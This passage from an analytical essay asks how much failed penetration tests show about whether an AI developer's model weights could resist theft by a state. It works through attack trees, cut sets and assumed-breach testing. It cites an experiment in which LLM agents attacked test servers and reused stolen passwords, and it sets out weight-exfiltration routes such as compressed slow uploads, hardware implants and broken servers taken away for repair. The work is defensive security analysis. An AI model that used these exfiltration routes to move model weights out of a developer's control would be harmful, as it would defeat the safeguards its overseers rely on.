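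Even carefully planned trials can depend on one another. In Erdem's experiment, 88 percent of server errors were immediately followed by another error. Claude broke into the web shop in 84 percent of its first 50 runs and in 54 percent of its last 50, although neither the model nor the target had changed.

The rule also applies only to the kind of attack that the trials sampled. Erdem recorded whether each model would take a password from the file server and try it on the remote login. Claude and Gemini never did so in 100 runs each, and Erdem puts the upper limit on their rate at 3.7 percent, using a formula slightly more cautious than the rule of three. Against identically configured servers, the qwen model did it in 57 percent of runs and GPT-4o-mini in 49 percent. Qwen kept its entire session in view and GPT-4o-mini took more turns, but Erdem could not establish which differences mattered.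 The low limit was accurate for Claude and Gemini as he had set them up, but it would have badly misled a defender who expected a different attacker.

The exclusions in the opening case are a more extreme version of this. Testers who may not bribe anyone have carried out no trials of bribery, so n = 0 and the rule of three sets no limit on how often bribery would succeed.

### Anderson's search for bugs

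In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson explains why defenders cannot expect to find the flaw that an attacker will use. He supposes that a large product such as Windows 2000 has a million bugs, and that finding any particular one takes a billion hours of testing on average. Paddy, an attacker with a day job, can test for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, dozens of PhDs and the equivalent of 10 million hours a year.

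With a million bugs to find, a tester finds one every 1,000 hours on average, so Paddy finds about one a year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000 and has a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's. But Anderson's inputs give Brian 10 million hours a year, which at one bug per 1,000 hours is 10,000 bugs, or 1 percent of the total. Brian would need 100 million hours a year to find 100,000.

The correction strengthens Anderson's argument. He expected Brian to find Paddy's bug after ten years, by which time Paddy would have found nine more. With the corrected arithmetic, Brian has only about a 10 percent chance of having found Paddy's first bug after ten years, even though he has worked 10,000 times as many hours as Paddy.

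The same model can estimate how often penetration testers would find nothing. For example, four testers working 40 hours a week for ten weeks would spend 1,600 hours. They would expect to find 1.6 bugs, and the chance that they find none is e⁻¹·⁶, or about 20 percent. The worked example therefore uses the miss rate that this model predicts for a respectable team testing a product with a million bugs.

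Most bugs, however, are useless to a thief. Anderson considers the possibility that only 1 percent are critical to security. He thinks this would make little difference to Paddy, who could recruit 100 volunteers or trade information with other attackers. It matters much more for the four testers, who would now expect to find only 0.016 critical bugs. They would have over a 98 percent chance of finding none, leaving all 10,000 for someone else to find. Their failure would therefore raise belief that the system resists the tested attacker from 50 percent to just over 50 percent.

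The model is crude, and its main simplification, treating all bugs as equally hard to find, exaggerates the problem. Real testers and attackers both find the easy bugs first, so they will find more of the same bugs than Anderson's arithmetic implies, and a test can be quite good at removing the flaws that an ordinary criminal would have used. Anderson also names two ways around this problem. A single fix, such as a new compiler, may remove thousands of bugs at once, and designers can make the security-critical part of a system small enough for someone to find all its bugs. A developer who keeps the weights behind a small, simple piece of software can learn more from the same 1,600 hours than one who relies on the whole company network.

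### The Swiss Post test of 2019

In 2019 Switzerland invited hackers to attack a new electronic voting system. According to Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), about 3,200 people from 137 countries took part between 25 February and 24 March. Of the 173 findings they submitted, the authorities confirmed 16, all in the lowest severity category. Nobody got into the system or manipulated a vote.

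The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Public intrusion test Swiss Post system 2019* explains what the test excluded. Hackers could not attack the cantons, the printing companies or Swiss Post's other services, because those organisations were not taking part. The rules also prohibited attempts to overload the system, though Swiss Post says that some people tried anyway and failed. Organisers paid nothing for attacks on voters' own devices or for false messages that tricked people into not following the procedure, because they could not simulate people's mistakes realistically. The Chancellery acknowledged that some forbidden attacks posed a relevant risk, and that the test was not meant to prove that nobody could hack e-voting.

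Swiss Post had also published the system's source code on 7 February. While the hackers were still at work, Lewis, Pereira and Teague (2019) reported a serious flaw in its cryptography in *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*. The system shuffled the encrypted votes to keep them anonymous and produced a mathematical proof that the shuffle had not changed any. They showed that an authority who knew certain secret values could alter votes during the shuffle and still produce a proof that passed verification.

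*How not to prove your election outcome* (2019) described a second flaw on 25 March, the day after the intrusion test ended. A dishonest decryption service could announce a false result for an encrypted vote, with a proof that passed verification. A fuller analysis under the same title, by Haines, Lewis and colleagues, found failures in the checks that let voters confirm their own votes and in the checks on the whole election.

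These flaws undermined the system's main selling point, that nobody could manipulate a single component to falsify votes without being noticed. By the time of its announcement, Swiss Post had counted three critical findings from the source code and none from the intrusion test. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Review Swiss Post system with individual verifiability 2019* records that Swiss Post withdrew the system from the votes of 19 May, and that the Chancellery later announced a review of its certification and authorisation procedures.

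The 3,200 participants found nothing critical partly because they were attacking from outside the system. The cheats that Lewis and colleagues describe are carried out by someone who runs part of the voting system. A hacker on the internet would first have had to take over that part, and would then have needed to understand the cryptography well enough to exploit it. The intrusion test would probably have produced the same official result whether or not the proofs were sound, so its likelihood ratio on that question was close to 1. A few specialists reading the code had a much better chance of finding the flaws.

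Swiss Post has continued to run public tests, most recently from 6 to 24 July 2026. Swiss Post's *Hacker test passed* (2026) reports that the hackers again found no critical vulnerabilities. They submitted 85 reports, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026), and Swiss Post confirmed six, including one of high severity that could have made the voting server unavailable. The organisers counted more than 403,000 accesses from 5,479 internet addresses, but these figures measure interest and can't be used as independent trials in the rule of three. The system may well be far better than it was in 2019, but a test with no critical findings is weak evidence of that, because the flawed version had the same result.

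### If states mostly use ordinary methods

The argument so far rests on the assumption that a state would get in by methods the testers could not use. The best reason to doubt this is a public talk from January 2016, *Disrupting Nation State Hackers*, by Rob Joyce, who then headed Tailored Access Operations, the NSA's hacking unit. He said that states use zero-days less than people think. The Register (2016) quotes him as saying that, for big corporate networks, "persistence and focus will get you in without a zero day", and that other routes are easier, less risky and more productive.

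Joyce recommended watching for methods that commercial testers use all the time. The Register mentions known flaws that a company has not patched. *The NSA Is Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2016) reports that Joyce considered stealing credentials more fruitful than zero-days, and Government Technology's *NSA's hacker in chief offers cyberprotection advice* adds malicious email attachments and SQL injection. If Joyce is right, a team that spends weeks trying stolen passwords and unpatched flaws is trying much of what a state would do first, so its failure should somewhat raise one's confidence in the company's defenses.

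Nevo, by contrast, called zero-days incredibly common, the "bread and butter" of attacks, in the interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He also pointed to Chinese regulations that require researchers to report vulnerabilities they find to the government, which he says passes them to its hackers. A state with a steady free supply of zero-days has less reason to use them sparingly. Joyce's talk is also more than ten years old, and the NSA had an interest in playing down its stockpile, the subject of Schneier's article.

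But even if Joyce described state practice accurately, he was describing a preference. States use easy methods against big corporate networks because those methods work there. When they stop working, an agency that badly wants the weights can turn to zero-days, implants or recruiters. A failed penetration test may show that the easier methods don't work, and so that theft would take a state more effort than usual. An agency with many possible targets might then go elsewhere, but one running a top-priority operation with the budget RAND gives its highest grade of attacker probably would not.

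The worked example can take account of Joyce's point. Suppose, again with invented figures, that systems that fall to a state often have ordinary weaknesses too, so the testers fail against them 80 percent of the time rather than always, and that the testers fail 95 percent of the time against a system that resists a state. "Resists" now has to mean that the system usually keeps the attacker out, which is close to how RAND words its security levels. The three products become 10, 36 and 4.75 percent, and belief that the system resists a state rises from 5 percent to about 9.4 percent, instead of the earlier 8.3 percent.

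The belief changes little because the testers would fail almost as often against a system that a state could enter (80 percent of the time) as against one that it could not (95 percent). If they instead failed only 20 percent of the time against any system that a state could enter, a far more generous assumption, they would be nearly as dangerous as the state. Even then, one failed attack would raise the belief that a state could not enter the system from 5 percent to just 20 percent.

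The revised figures remove the 10 percent ceiling because the testers are now slightly more likely to fail if the system resists a state than if it does not. Each independent failure would multiply the odds that it does by 0.95/0.8, or about 1.19. Ten failures would raise belief that the system resists a state to 38 percent, and twenty would raise it to 78 percent. In theory, a developer could therefore become confident that its system resists foreign intelligence services by hiring the same firm twenty times.

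That calculation is wrong because it treats the tests as independent. The 80 percent figure describes a range of possible systems. Out of every ten that a state could break into, two have an ordinary weakness that this team would find and eight do not. If a state could break into the developer's system, and the team has searched it properly and found nothing, it is probably one of the eight. When the same people return with the same skills and the same methods forbidden, they are almost certain to fail again whether or not a state could get in, so the second failure has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

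Running the test again can be worthwhile for other reasons. The developer may have installed new software since the last test, and the team may have learned new techniques. A different team would add more, because different testers find different bugs, as Anderson pointed out. But varied attacks can still share the same limits. GPT-4o-mini went through its attack in 98 different sequences of phases in 100 runs, but every run began with the same instructions about which tools and phases to use. Likewise, a new firm working under the old rules of engagement would have new ideas about passwords and unpatched servers, but its test would provide no evidence about bribery. If the same firm tested an unchanged system ten times, its ten reports together would justify little more than the 9.4 percent that the first one did.

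## Attack trees with tested and untested branches

Stealing model weights takes several steps, and the rules of engagement in the opening case forbade only some of them. A spy who has bribed an engineer still has to get terabytes of data out of the company, and the testers may have spent weeks trying to get a dummy file out. The developer might therefore argue that the test is also evidence about attacks that use bribery, even though the testers bribed nobody. Whether that is right depends on which steps the testers tried and what the rules allowed them to use.

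### Costs at OR nodes and AND nodes

An attack tree is a diagram that breaks an attacker's goal into alternative paths and the steps each path needs. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, uses the example of a safe. The goal at the top is to open the safe, and below it are four ways to do so: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, and installing it badly so that it is easy to open later. Any of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. An AND node requires every step below it. To overhear the combination, for example, a thief must listen in on the owner and also get the owner to say it aloud. The steps at the bottom, which the analyst doesn't divide further, are the leaves.

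The analyst estimates a cost for each leaf and works upwards. An OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, because the attacker will choose that one, and an AND node costs the sum of its steps. In Schneier's example, which uses made-up figures, the cheapest way in without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more and the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because the thief switches to threats.

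Mauw and Oostdijk (2005), in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, put this on a mathematical footing. They define an attack as a collection of leaf steps that together achieve the goal, and a tree as a compact way of writing down a set of attacks. If c(s) is the cost of step s, the cost of the goal is

min over all attacks A of Σ c(s), adding up the steps s in A.

An analyst can find this minimum by listing every attack and comparing the totals, or by working up the tree one node at a time. Mauw and Oostdijk prove that the two methods give the same result as long as the operations satisfy a few rules of ordinary algebra. The main one is distributivity, which holds here because x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z).

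If penetration testers spend 30 weeks on a step without success, they learn only a lower bound on the effort it takes. An attacker with the same skills and means is expected to need at least that much, though the team may have missed something. The same formula works with these bounds in place of the actual efforts. If no step's bound is higher than the effort the step actually takes, then no attack's total is too high either, so the smallest total is a valid lower bound for the whole theft.

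If nobody has tested a step, the lower bound on its cost to the attacker is zero. The true cost may be enormous, but the test provides no evidence of that. Because the attacker takes the cheapest path, a single path made up entirely of untested steps brings the bound for the whole tree to zero, however thoroughly the testers covered everything else.

### A tree for model weights

The figures below are invented for illustration. They are measured in tester-weeks (one tester working for one week), and the tree has only three paths.

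On the remote path, an attacker breaks into the developer's network, moves to the store that holds the weights, and sends them out. The developer gave the testers a login to start inside, which left the break-in untested. The testers tried for 30 tester-weeks to reach the weight store and for another 20 to send out a dummy file, and failed at both. A recruited employee can already read the weights and only needs to get them out. A hardware implant, fitted to a server before delivery, copies the weights and transmits them with its own radio.

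| Path | Getting in | Reaching the weights | Getting the data out | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attack | 0 (untested) | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Recruited employee | 0 (untested) | Not needed | 20 | 20 |
| Hardware implant | 0 (untested) | Not needed | 0 (untested) | 0 |

The bound for theft is the smallest of the three totals, which is 0.

The recruited employee's 20 is still a gain. Nobody tested recruitment, but the developer has evidence about a path that begins with it, because the employee has to get past a control that the testers attacked. That evidence holds only if the employee is no better at getting data out than the testers were. An engineer may know which transfers the monitoring software ignores, or have the authority to approve a transfer, and then the 20 does not apply.

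Now suppose the developer moves its servers into a room with shielding that blocks radio signals. The testers spend 15 tester-weeks trying to get a signal out with a small transmitter, and fail. An implant could instead send its data over the ordinary network, but the data would have to pass the same exit control as in any other attack, which has a bound of 20 tester-weeks. The lowest bound on any implant path is therefore 15 tester-weeks, and this is also the bound for theft as a whole. The developer has raised the bound without learning anything about how hard it is to plant an implant.

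### What one zero-day changes

The testers measured the figure of 30 tester-weeks without using zero-days. It does not apply to an attacker who has one, because a flaw in the software that guards the weight store might let that attacker through in an afternoon. Each result therefore needs a label that states both the step and the means, such as "reaching the weight store from an ordinary login, with public tools and known flaws: 30 tester-weeks".

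The analyst has to add these labels by hand. Oliveira, Nicoletti and colleagues (2025), in *An ontological lens on attack trees*, point out that the standard notation has no element for the attacker, the attacker's capabilities or the weakness the attacker exploits. An unlabeled "30" beside a leaf looks like a property of the system, but it depends just as much on who was attacking. Brundage and colleagues similarly recommend that every finding in an audit of an AI company come with explicit assumptions and lapse when those assumptions no longer hold.

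The bounds change quickly once the attacker has a zero-day. Assume that the attacker already owns it, so that using it adds no cost.

| Path | After shielding, no zero-day | Zero-day opens the weight store | It defeats the exit control too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote attack | 50 | 20 | 0 |
| Recruited employee | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Hardware implant | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Theft (cheapest path) | 15 | 15 | 0 |

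A zero-day that opens only the weight store takes 30 off the remote path's total but leaves the overall bound unchanged, since the remote path never had the lowest total. If the exit control runs the same vulnerable software, every path's total drops to zero, because a recruited employee can use the flaw as well as a remote attacker can, and an implant no longer needs its radio.

Adding up the costs of the steps in a path is only safe if the attacker has to pay for each step separately. In *A Unified Compositional View of Attack Tree Metrics*, Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg (2025) give the example of an intruder who must pass a turnstile and then a door to enter an office. He can pass the turnstile by distracting the guard for $30 or forging a badge for $100, and the door by following an employee in for $80 or forging a badge for $100. Taking the cheaper option at each obstacle costs $30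 + $80 = $110. But one forged badge opens both, so the cheapest attack costs $100.

A zero-day can work like the badge. Suppose the true effort is 30 tester-weeks to reach the weight store and 20 to get the data out, and that finding a zero-day that defeats both steps would take 40. An analyst who looks at one step at a time will reject the zero-day, because ordinary methods take less effort at each step, and will put the total at 50. An attacker who looks at the whole path will find the zero-day and need only 40. The analyst's error is dangerous because a lower bound that exceeds the true effort gives false assurance.

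A cautious analyst can avoid this by using the figure for the hardest step at an AND node instead of the sum. The attacker must spend at least enough to get through that step, however much one tool helps with the others. The remote path's bound then falls from 50 to 30, and the office intruder's falls from $110 to $80, which is below the true $100. The rule accounts for shared tools but not for means the testers never had, such as a zero-day that makes the 30 inapplicable.

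*k-Zero Day Safety* (Wang, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) treats the likelihood of unknown flaws as unmeasurable and instead counts how many distinct ones an attacker would need. In its example, an attacker wants control of the second of two servers behind a firewall. Both servers run the same remote login service. The attacker could use a flaw in the first server's web service or in the firewall, and then one in the second server's login service. But the attacker could also use the same login flaw on both servers, so one unknown flaw is enough. If the administrator limits which addresses may connect to the first server's login service, every route needs two distinct flaws.

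A scanner that looks for known flaws would rate the two arrangements as equally secure, but the count distinguishes them. It also shows why RAND asks for *independent* layers of protection at its higher security levels. If eight layers all depend on one vulnerable login service, an attacker may need only one zero-day to get through all of them.

The count does not measure how many zero-days the attacker has. Wang and colleagues prove that computing it exactly is NP-hard, so it can become impractical on large networks, although checking whether the count exceeds a small fixed number is much easier. In *An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues add that the method assumes a complete map of the possible attacks.

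### Steps that block every path

A cut set is a group of steps such that an attacker who can do none of them cannot reach the goal. In the shielded room example, getting data past the exit control and getting a radio signal through the shielding form a cut set. A remote attacker and a recruited employee must both get data past the exit control, and an implant must either do the same or get a signal through the shielding.

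Any successful attacker has to carry out at least one step in the cut set. Theft therefore costs at least as much as the cheapest of these steps, which here is the smaller of 20 and 15. The developer can make the same calculation for every cut set in the tree and keep the best answer:

lower bound for theft = max over all cut sets K of min b(s), taking the steps s in K,

where b(s) is the tested bound for step s. This always gives the same result as the cautious rule of counting only the hardest step on each path. It holds even when one tool serves several steps, provided that each b(s) applies to the attacker in question.

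A developer can therefore get a bound above zero without testing every step, but it must test every step in at least one cut set. The 35 tester-weeks spent on the exit control and the shielding produced the whole bound of 15. The 30 spent trying to reach the weight store added nothing to the bound, though they may have revealed weaknesses that the developer needed to fix. If the developer can pay for five more tester-weeks, it should use them on the shielding. The bound would rise to 20 if the testers failed again, whereas five more weeks on the weight store would leave it at 15.

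Choosing which steps to defend is harder than calculating what they cost the attacker. Mauw and Oostdijk give this as an example of a question that an analyst cannot answer reliably by working up the tree. For example, a burglar can steal a key, force the lock or pick the lock, and must then open the door. If, using invented prices, preventing each of the three methods costs $4 and securing the door costs $10, an owner who buys the cheapest defence against each attack separately spends $12. Securing the door stops all three attacks for $10, but the owner has to consider them together to see this.

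For model weights, the most attractive shared step is getting the data out, because the file is so large. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes and the company's systems let no more than 10 gigabytes a day leave unexamined. A thief who stays within that limit needs 200 days. But the file size is uncertain, because a thief can compress the weights first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) considers a thief who does this and must upload slowly to avoid detection. If the thief can compress the weights to a tenth of their size, also an invented figure, the upload takes 20 days.

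The limit is useful for the whole tree only if every path goes through it. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) describes an exit control for a server that runs a model for customers. The design assumes that the attacker already controls the server completely, but it benefits from the fact that the server's legitimate output is text that a second system can largely predict. The paper excludes attackers who upload the weights through an engineer's laptop, steal the device that holds them, or leak them through side channels such as the timing of responses. A test of this control could therefore give a strong bound on theft through the server's answers but none on theft through an engineer's laptop, and the developer would need other tested controls to complete the cut set.

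The bound also depends on how the developer enforces the limit. If software counts the outgoing data, a flaw in that software may remove the limit, and a bound measured without zero-days will not hold against an attacker who has one. If the limit comes from a slow cable, even an attacker with many zero-days cannot make the cable carry more data than its physical capacity allows, so this part of the bound applies to states as well as to testers. The attacker's best response is then to look for another way to get data out of the room.

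### Probabilities in place of costs

Analysts also use trees to estimate the chance that an attack succeeds. At an AND node they multiply the probabilities of the steps. At an OR node, Buldas, Gadyatskaya and colleagues (2018), in *Attribute Evaluation on Attack Trees with Incomplete Information*, give addition as the usual rule, which is a reasonable approximation when the probabilities are small. Two alternatives with a 60 percent chance each would add up to 120 percent. For an attacker who tries every alternative, and whose attempts are independent, the exact formula is

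1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

If the attacker has only one try, the analyst takes the largest of the probabilities instead.

An untested step gets an upper limit of 100 percent on its probability of success, which corresponds to a lower bound of zero on its cost. If the only evidence for a tested step is one failed attempt, its limit is still 95 percent. Multiplying the limits for two such steps gives about 90 percent, but the developer should be less confident in that product than in either limit alone, because it could be wrong if either limit is wrong.

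Multiplying probabilities at an AND node assumes that the steps are independent, meaning that success at one does not change the chance of success at the next. Suppose an attacker inside the network has a 20 percent chance of reaching the weight store and a 20 percent chance of getting data past the exit control. If the steps are independent, the chance of doing both is 4 percent. Now suppose that both steps succeed if the attacker has a particular zero-day and fail otherwise, and that there is a 20 percent chance the attacker has it. Each step still has a 20 percent chance of success, but so does the whole attack, which is five times the 4 percent found by multiplying.

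Mistakes of calculation occur even in fields with long experience of trees. The nuclear industry relies almost exclusively on them for its probabilistic risk assessments, according to *Can We Trust PSA?*, which reports a comparison in which the standard technique gave wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. (Reactor engineers use "cut set" the other way round, for a group of faults that together cause the accident.)

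### Paths that nobody drew

The formula takes the minimum over the attacks in the tree, so a missing path can only make the bound too high. In the shielded room example, one path is easy to miss. An implant could copy the weights, transmit nothing, and wait until the server breaks down and a technician takes it away for repair. This path avoids both the exit control and the shielding. Nobody has tested it, so the bound should have been 0 instead of 15.

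Schneier recommends showing a finished tree to someone else, adding whatever that person thinks of, and repeating this, perhaps over several months. He accepts that the analyst may still forget an attack. RAND's list of vectors is a good source of branches, though *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) calls for further analysis of threats to model weights.

Reviewers can be poor at noticing gaps. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, gave people diagrams of the reasons a car might not start, with different numbers of branches. Both students and experienced mechanics were largely insensitive to what was missing. When branches that account for 40 percent of breakdowns are left out, for example, the estimate for "all other problems" should rise by 40 percentage points. *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* reported later experiments in which people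 who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased, but still did not adjust fully.

A security expert who approves a developer's attack tree may therefore be approving mainly the branches it already has. It would be better for the expert to draw a separate tree before seeing the developer's. Oliveira and colleagues suspect, but did not test, that two people working separately on the same scenario would produce completely different trees. If they are right, that is a serious objection to relying on any single tree, but it also makes comparing two trees more informative.

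The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many paths both analysts missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then check what fraction of a second catch is marked. Suppose each analyst finds 20 paths and 10 appear on both lists. The second analyst has found half of the first analyst's paths. If the second analyst has also found half of all paths, there are 40 in total. The two have found 30 between them, so 10 are missing. This estimate assumes that the analysts work independently and that all paths are equally easy to think of. Two security experts have usually read the same reports, so they will tend to think of the same paths, and the true number missing is probably higher than 10.

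Missing branches do more harm in security than in engineering. Peterseim and Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg remark that a fault tree is an attack tree in which nature is the attacker. But nature doesn't look for the easiest path. An engineer who leaves out a fault that causes one breakdown in a thousand will still estimate the breakdown rate almost correctly. If a security analyst leaves out an unusual but easy attack, a capable adversary may find it and use it every time. The adversary may also invent an attack after the analyst has finished, perhaps in response to controls the developer installed because of the tree.

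### Values that nobody knows

Buldas and colleagues found that, in practice, splitting an attack into smaller steps does not make each step easier to estimate, as it is supposed to. A bank may have good statistics on card skimming, in which criminals copy cards at cash machines, but not on one technical variety of it. The analyst needs numbers for the detailed leaves of the tree, but the data describe the broader attack further up.

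Penetration testing can produce the same mismatch. Testers may report that they worked on the remote path for 50 tester-weeks without recording how many they spent on each step. The developer then cannot reuse the result for a recruited employee, who skips some of those steps. Buldas and colleagues propose a method that looks for values for the whole tree that fit whatever the analyst knows, including a value for a broad attack or a belief that one attack is more frequent than another. If the information is inconsistent, the method finds a compromise or identifies the conflicting assumptions. They tried it in a case study of cash machines. A developer can more simply ask the testers to log their time by step.

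Other methods replace single numbers with ranges. Dang, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga (2024), in *Fuzzy quantitative attack tree analysis*, put a "fuzzy number" on each leaf, so an expert can estimate that recruiting an engineer would take around 20 weeks of effort, within a range of 5 to 60. Their algorithm carries this uncertainty up to the top of the tree. *QuADTool* (2024) describes software that takes an error margin for each input, along with the probability that the margin is right, and calculates a margin for the final result. The software can derive inputs from statistics when they exist, but no developer has useful statistics on how often its engineers accept bribes.

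Using these methods is more honest than giving single figures, but the untested steps remain untested. Suppose an expert judges that recruiting an employee would take the equivalent of at least 5 tester-weeks and planting an implant at least 100. Adding these estimates to the tree with the shielded room gives bounds of 50 for the remote path, 25 for the recruited employee and 115 for the implant. The bound for theft rises from 15 to 25 entirely because of one person's opinion, on a subject where RAND's experts disagreed more than on most. A developer who uses such estimates should publish both theft bounds and explain where the difference comes from.

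*Towards Principled Analysis and Mitigation of Space Cyber Risks* (2025), a study of threats to satellites and their ground systems, proposes handling zero-days with "what if" analyses and an explicit allowance for uncertainty in the model itself. The table in which one zero-day defeats first the weight store and then the exit control is a small analysis of this kind. It shows the developer which single failure would matter most, without needing an estimate of how likely the zero-day is.

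Arithmetic can also make rough values look more exact than they are. In the example, the 20 for the exit control is how many tester-weeks the developer was willing to pay for. The testers might have succeeded in week 21, or never. The values may also be in different units, such as money for a bribe and tester-weeks for labour. Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer (2012), in *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees*, insist that a number from a tree is meaningful only as the answer to a precisely worded question. The remote path takes 50 tester-weeks of effort, for example, but an attacker who has ten people, or who prepares two steps at the same time, may finish it in fewer than 50 weeks. O'Reilly's *An Alternative* notes that costs based on hiring specialists may be quite wrong for an attacker who is a skilled intruder himself, and time may then be the better measure.

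### What the developer gains from the tree

The tree gives the developer in the opening case some support for the argument about bribery. The exit test is evidence about a recruited employee, as long as the employee has no better way out than the testers had. The tree also replaces a vague "they failed" with the checkable claim that an attacker with the testers' means should need at least 15 tester-weeks on any of the three paths. A critic can dispute this by naming a fourth path or showing that an attacker can get round the shielding.

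None of this automatically extends to a state attacker. If the target attacker has a zero-day that defeats the exit control, the bound is zero and stays zero until someone tests the remaining defences on the assumption that the exit control has already been defeated. Granting the testers that step can supply a missing value, but more weeks of testing under the old rules cannot. A better formula cannot supply it either, because every formula here starts from the values at the leaves.

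When no cut set is fully tested, the tree's list of zeros is its most useful part. Schneier suggests using a tree to list the assumptions a system's security depends on. For example, the security of an email encryption program might rely on nobody being able to successfully bribe its programmers. The developer's list would include the assumptions that nobody has tampered with the servers before delivery and that no broken server leaves the building with the weights still on it. The developer could deal with the broken servers this month by destroying their storage on site, without hiring testers.

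## Giving testers the step they may not take

If the rules forbid testers to bribe an engineer, the developer can ask an engineer to help them. The testers then start with the inside help a spy would have had to recruit, and they spend their time on the rest of the theft. This is a granted step, meaning that the developer gives the testers something instead of making them achieve it. In an attack tree, the forbidden step is given a difficulty of zero, and the test measures the steps after it.

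Commercial testers call the practice assumed breach, because the test starts by assuming that an attacker has already got past the outer defences. TIBER-EU calls it a leg-up. The European Commission's regulation on bank tests defines a leg-up as help or information that the control team gives to testers who cannot advance on their own, when there is no other reasonable way forward. Lack of time is an acceptable reason to give one. In an assumed-breach test, testers usually get access at the start, whereas a bank usually withholds help until they are stuck. Waiting also produces some evidence about the difficult step, but testers who spend nine of their twelve weeks trying to get in have only three left to test everything inside.

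In US military exercises, neutral controllers can use a "white card" to declare that something has happened. A card might give the red team a working login, which the team then uses on the real network. Controllers might also use a card to declare that an attack has cut a radio link. The exercise then tests how people cope without the link, but provides no evidence that anyone could have cut it. A report that mentions white cards therefore needs to specify what each one granted.

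The client authorises the grant in a commercial test, the control team in a bank's test, and the controllers in a military exercise. But they can grant only what is theirs. In September 2019, sheriff's deputies in Iowa arrested two testers from the security firm Coalfire inside a county courthouse. The state's court administration had hired the testers, but the county owned the building and its officials did not know about the test. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An AI developer would likewise need the cloud company's agreement to alter a rented server, and the engineer's agreement to play a traitor.

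### What a grant does to the evidence

In the worked example with invented figures, one ordinary failed test left an 8.3 percent probability that the system resists a state attacker and a 75 percent probability that it resists only the tested attacker. Suppose the developer now gives a second team a foothold that a state could plausibly obtain.

| Hypothesis | Belief before the granted test | Chance that the testers fail | Belief after they fail |
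|---|---|---|---|
| The system falls to the tested attacker | 16.7% | 20% | 8% |
| It resists the tested attacker but falls to a state | 75% | 40% | 73% |
| It resists both | 8.3% | 90% | 18% |

If the testers had failed a second time under the old rules, the probability that the system can resist a state would have risen to only 9.6 percent. Their failure after being granted the excluded step raises it more, because with that step they could have exposed a system that only a state can enter.

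A success proves less when testers are given a step. If they reach the weights from a granted foothold, the system might still resist a state, because the state might never have obtained that foothold. This is why the chance of failure in the last row is 90 percent and not 100. In this example, a success would cut belief that the system resists a state to 1.4 percent, whereas a success in the ordinary test would have cut it to zero. Defenders sometimes dismiss the findings of an assumed-breach test by saying that nobody would have got that far. To support this, they would need some evidence from outside the test that the granted step is hard.

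### A substitute for each excluded class

The developer's staff can substitute for a zero-day by running the testers' program on a chosen machine, with the same rights that a flaw would have given an attacker. The level of rights matters because a flaw in a web browser may let an attacker do only what the browser can do, while a flaw in the core of the operating system gives control of everything on the machine.

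The testers then record when they reach the weights, and the defenders' logs later show when anyone noticed. If the testers need nine days to reach the weights, and the defenders spot them on the fourth day and cut them off on the fifth, the network has contained the intrusion. If the defenders had not spotted them until the twelfth day, the weights would already have been gone for three days.

A state's program might be harder to spot than the testers' program, so detection on the fourth day may be optimistic. The developer can allow for this by setting its monitoring software to ignore the testers' program on the first machine. This gives the testers stealth as well as entry, so the defenders have to notice the intrusion from network traffic or access logs. The test still doesn't show how hard the flaw would be to find, or whether the attacker has another one for the next barrier.

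More grants can solve part of that problem. RAND asks for four independent layers of security at SL4. Testers who start outside all four and fail at the outermost provide no evidence about the other three. The developer could instead run four tests, each of which gives the testers a way through three layers and leaves a different one in place. If the testers fail every time, an attacker with zero-days for any three layers would still have to get through one that stopped these testers, but an attacker with zero-days for all four would not.

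The developer can easily imitate an implant that is already in place by connecting a small computer that the testers control, or by altering one server to accept their commands. The test can then show whether the network blocks an unfamiliar device, whether the altered server can reach the weights and send them out, and how long the change goes unnoticed. The few people who make the change must keep it secret and undo it afterwards, since a real intruder could use an altered server left in the rack.

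A real implant might be smaller, and it might do nothing for two years, which no twelve-week test can imitate. The test also skips the inspection of new equipment. A developer could test that separately by mixing 10 altered servers into a delivery of 50 and counting how many the inspectors find. If they find nine, the developer has a detection rate for that alteration, but it may be a poor guide to the rate for an alteration made by an intelligence service with access to the factory.

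To test close access, the developer can put a tester inside the building with a badge and no escort. The tester can find out whether network sockets in meeting rooms work, whether the server cabinets are locked, and how long a stranger can stand beside them before anyone asks a question. A tester who starts in a corridor still has to get into the server hall, while one who starts in the hall tests only the cabinets and the machines. Neither finds out how hard it would have been to get past the guards at the front door. A tester with ordinary equipment also cannot show what a specialist team could read from the machines' electrical leakage.

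To simulate recruitment, the testers need a consenting employee who follows their instructions. The test can then measure how much one person can access, whether the rule requiring two people to approve a transfer works in practice, and whether anyone questions the unusual requests. A real recruit also volunteers what he knows, so the developer should tell the employee to help as much as he can and promise in writing not to punish him for it.

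The cooperating employee still differs from a real traitor. He knows he will not go to prison, so he may act more calmly, and his colleagues may find him less suspicious. A real traitor might also refuse the riskiest instructions. The test does not measure how many employees would accept a bribe, or how many bribes it would take. If the two-person rule stops the testers, the developer could repeat the test with a second cooperating employee, since an agency that can recruit one person may be able to recruit two.

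In all four cases, the tools the testers lack may matter again later in the attack. For instance, an implant in the server that collects security logs could delete the evidence of the rest of the attack. A test that grants testers an implant in an ordinary server would not reveal this risk.

### Where the testers start

A developer can make an assumed-breach test look reassuring by choosing a harmless starting point. Here are invented results from four tests of the same network, each limited to 10 tester-weeks.

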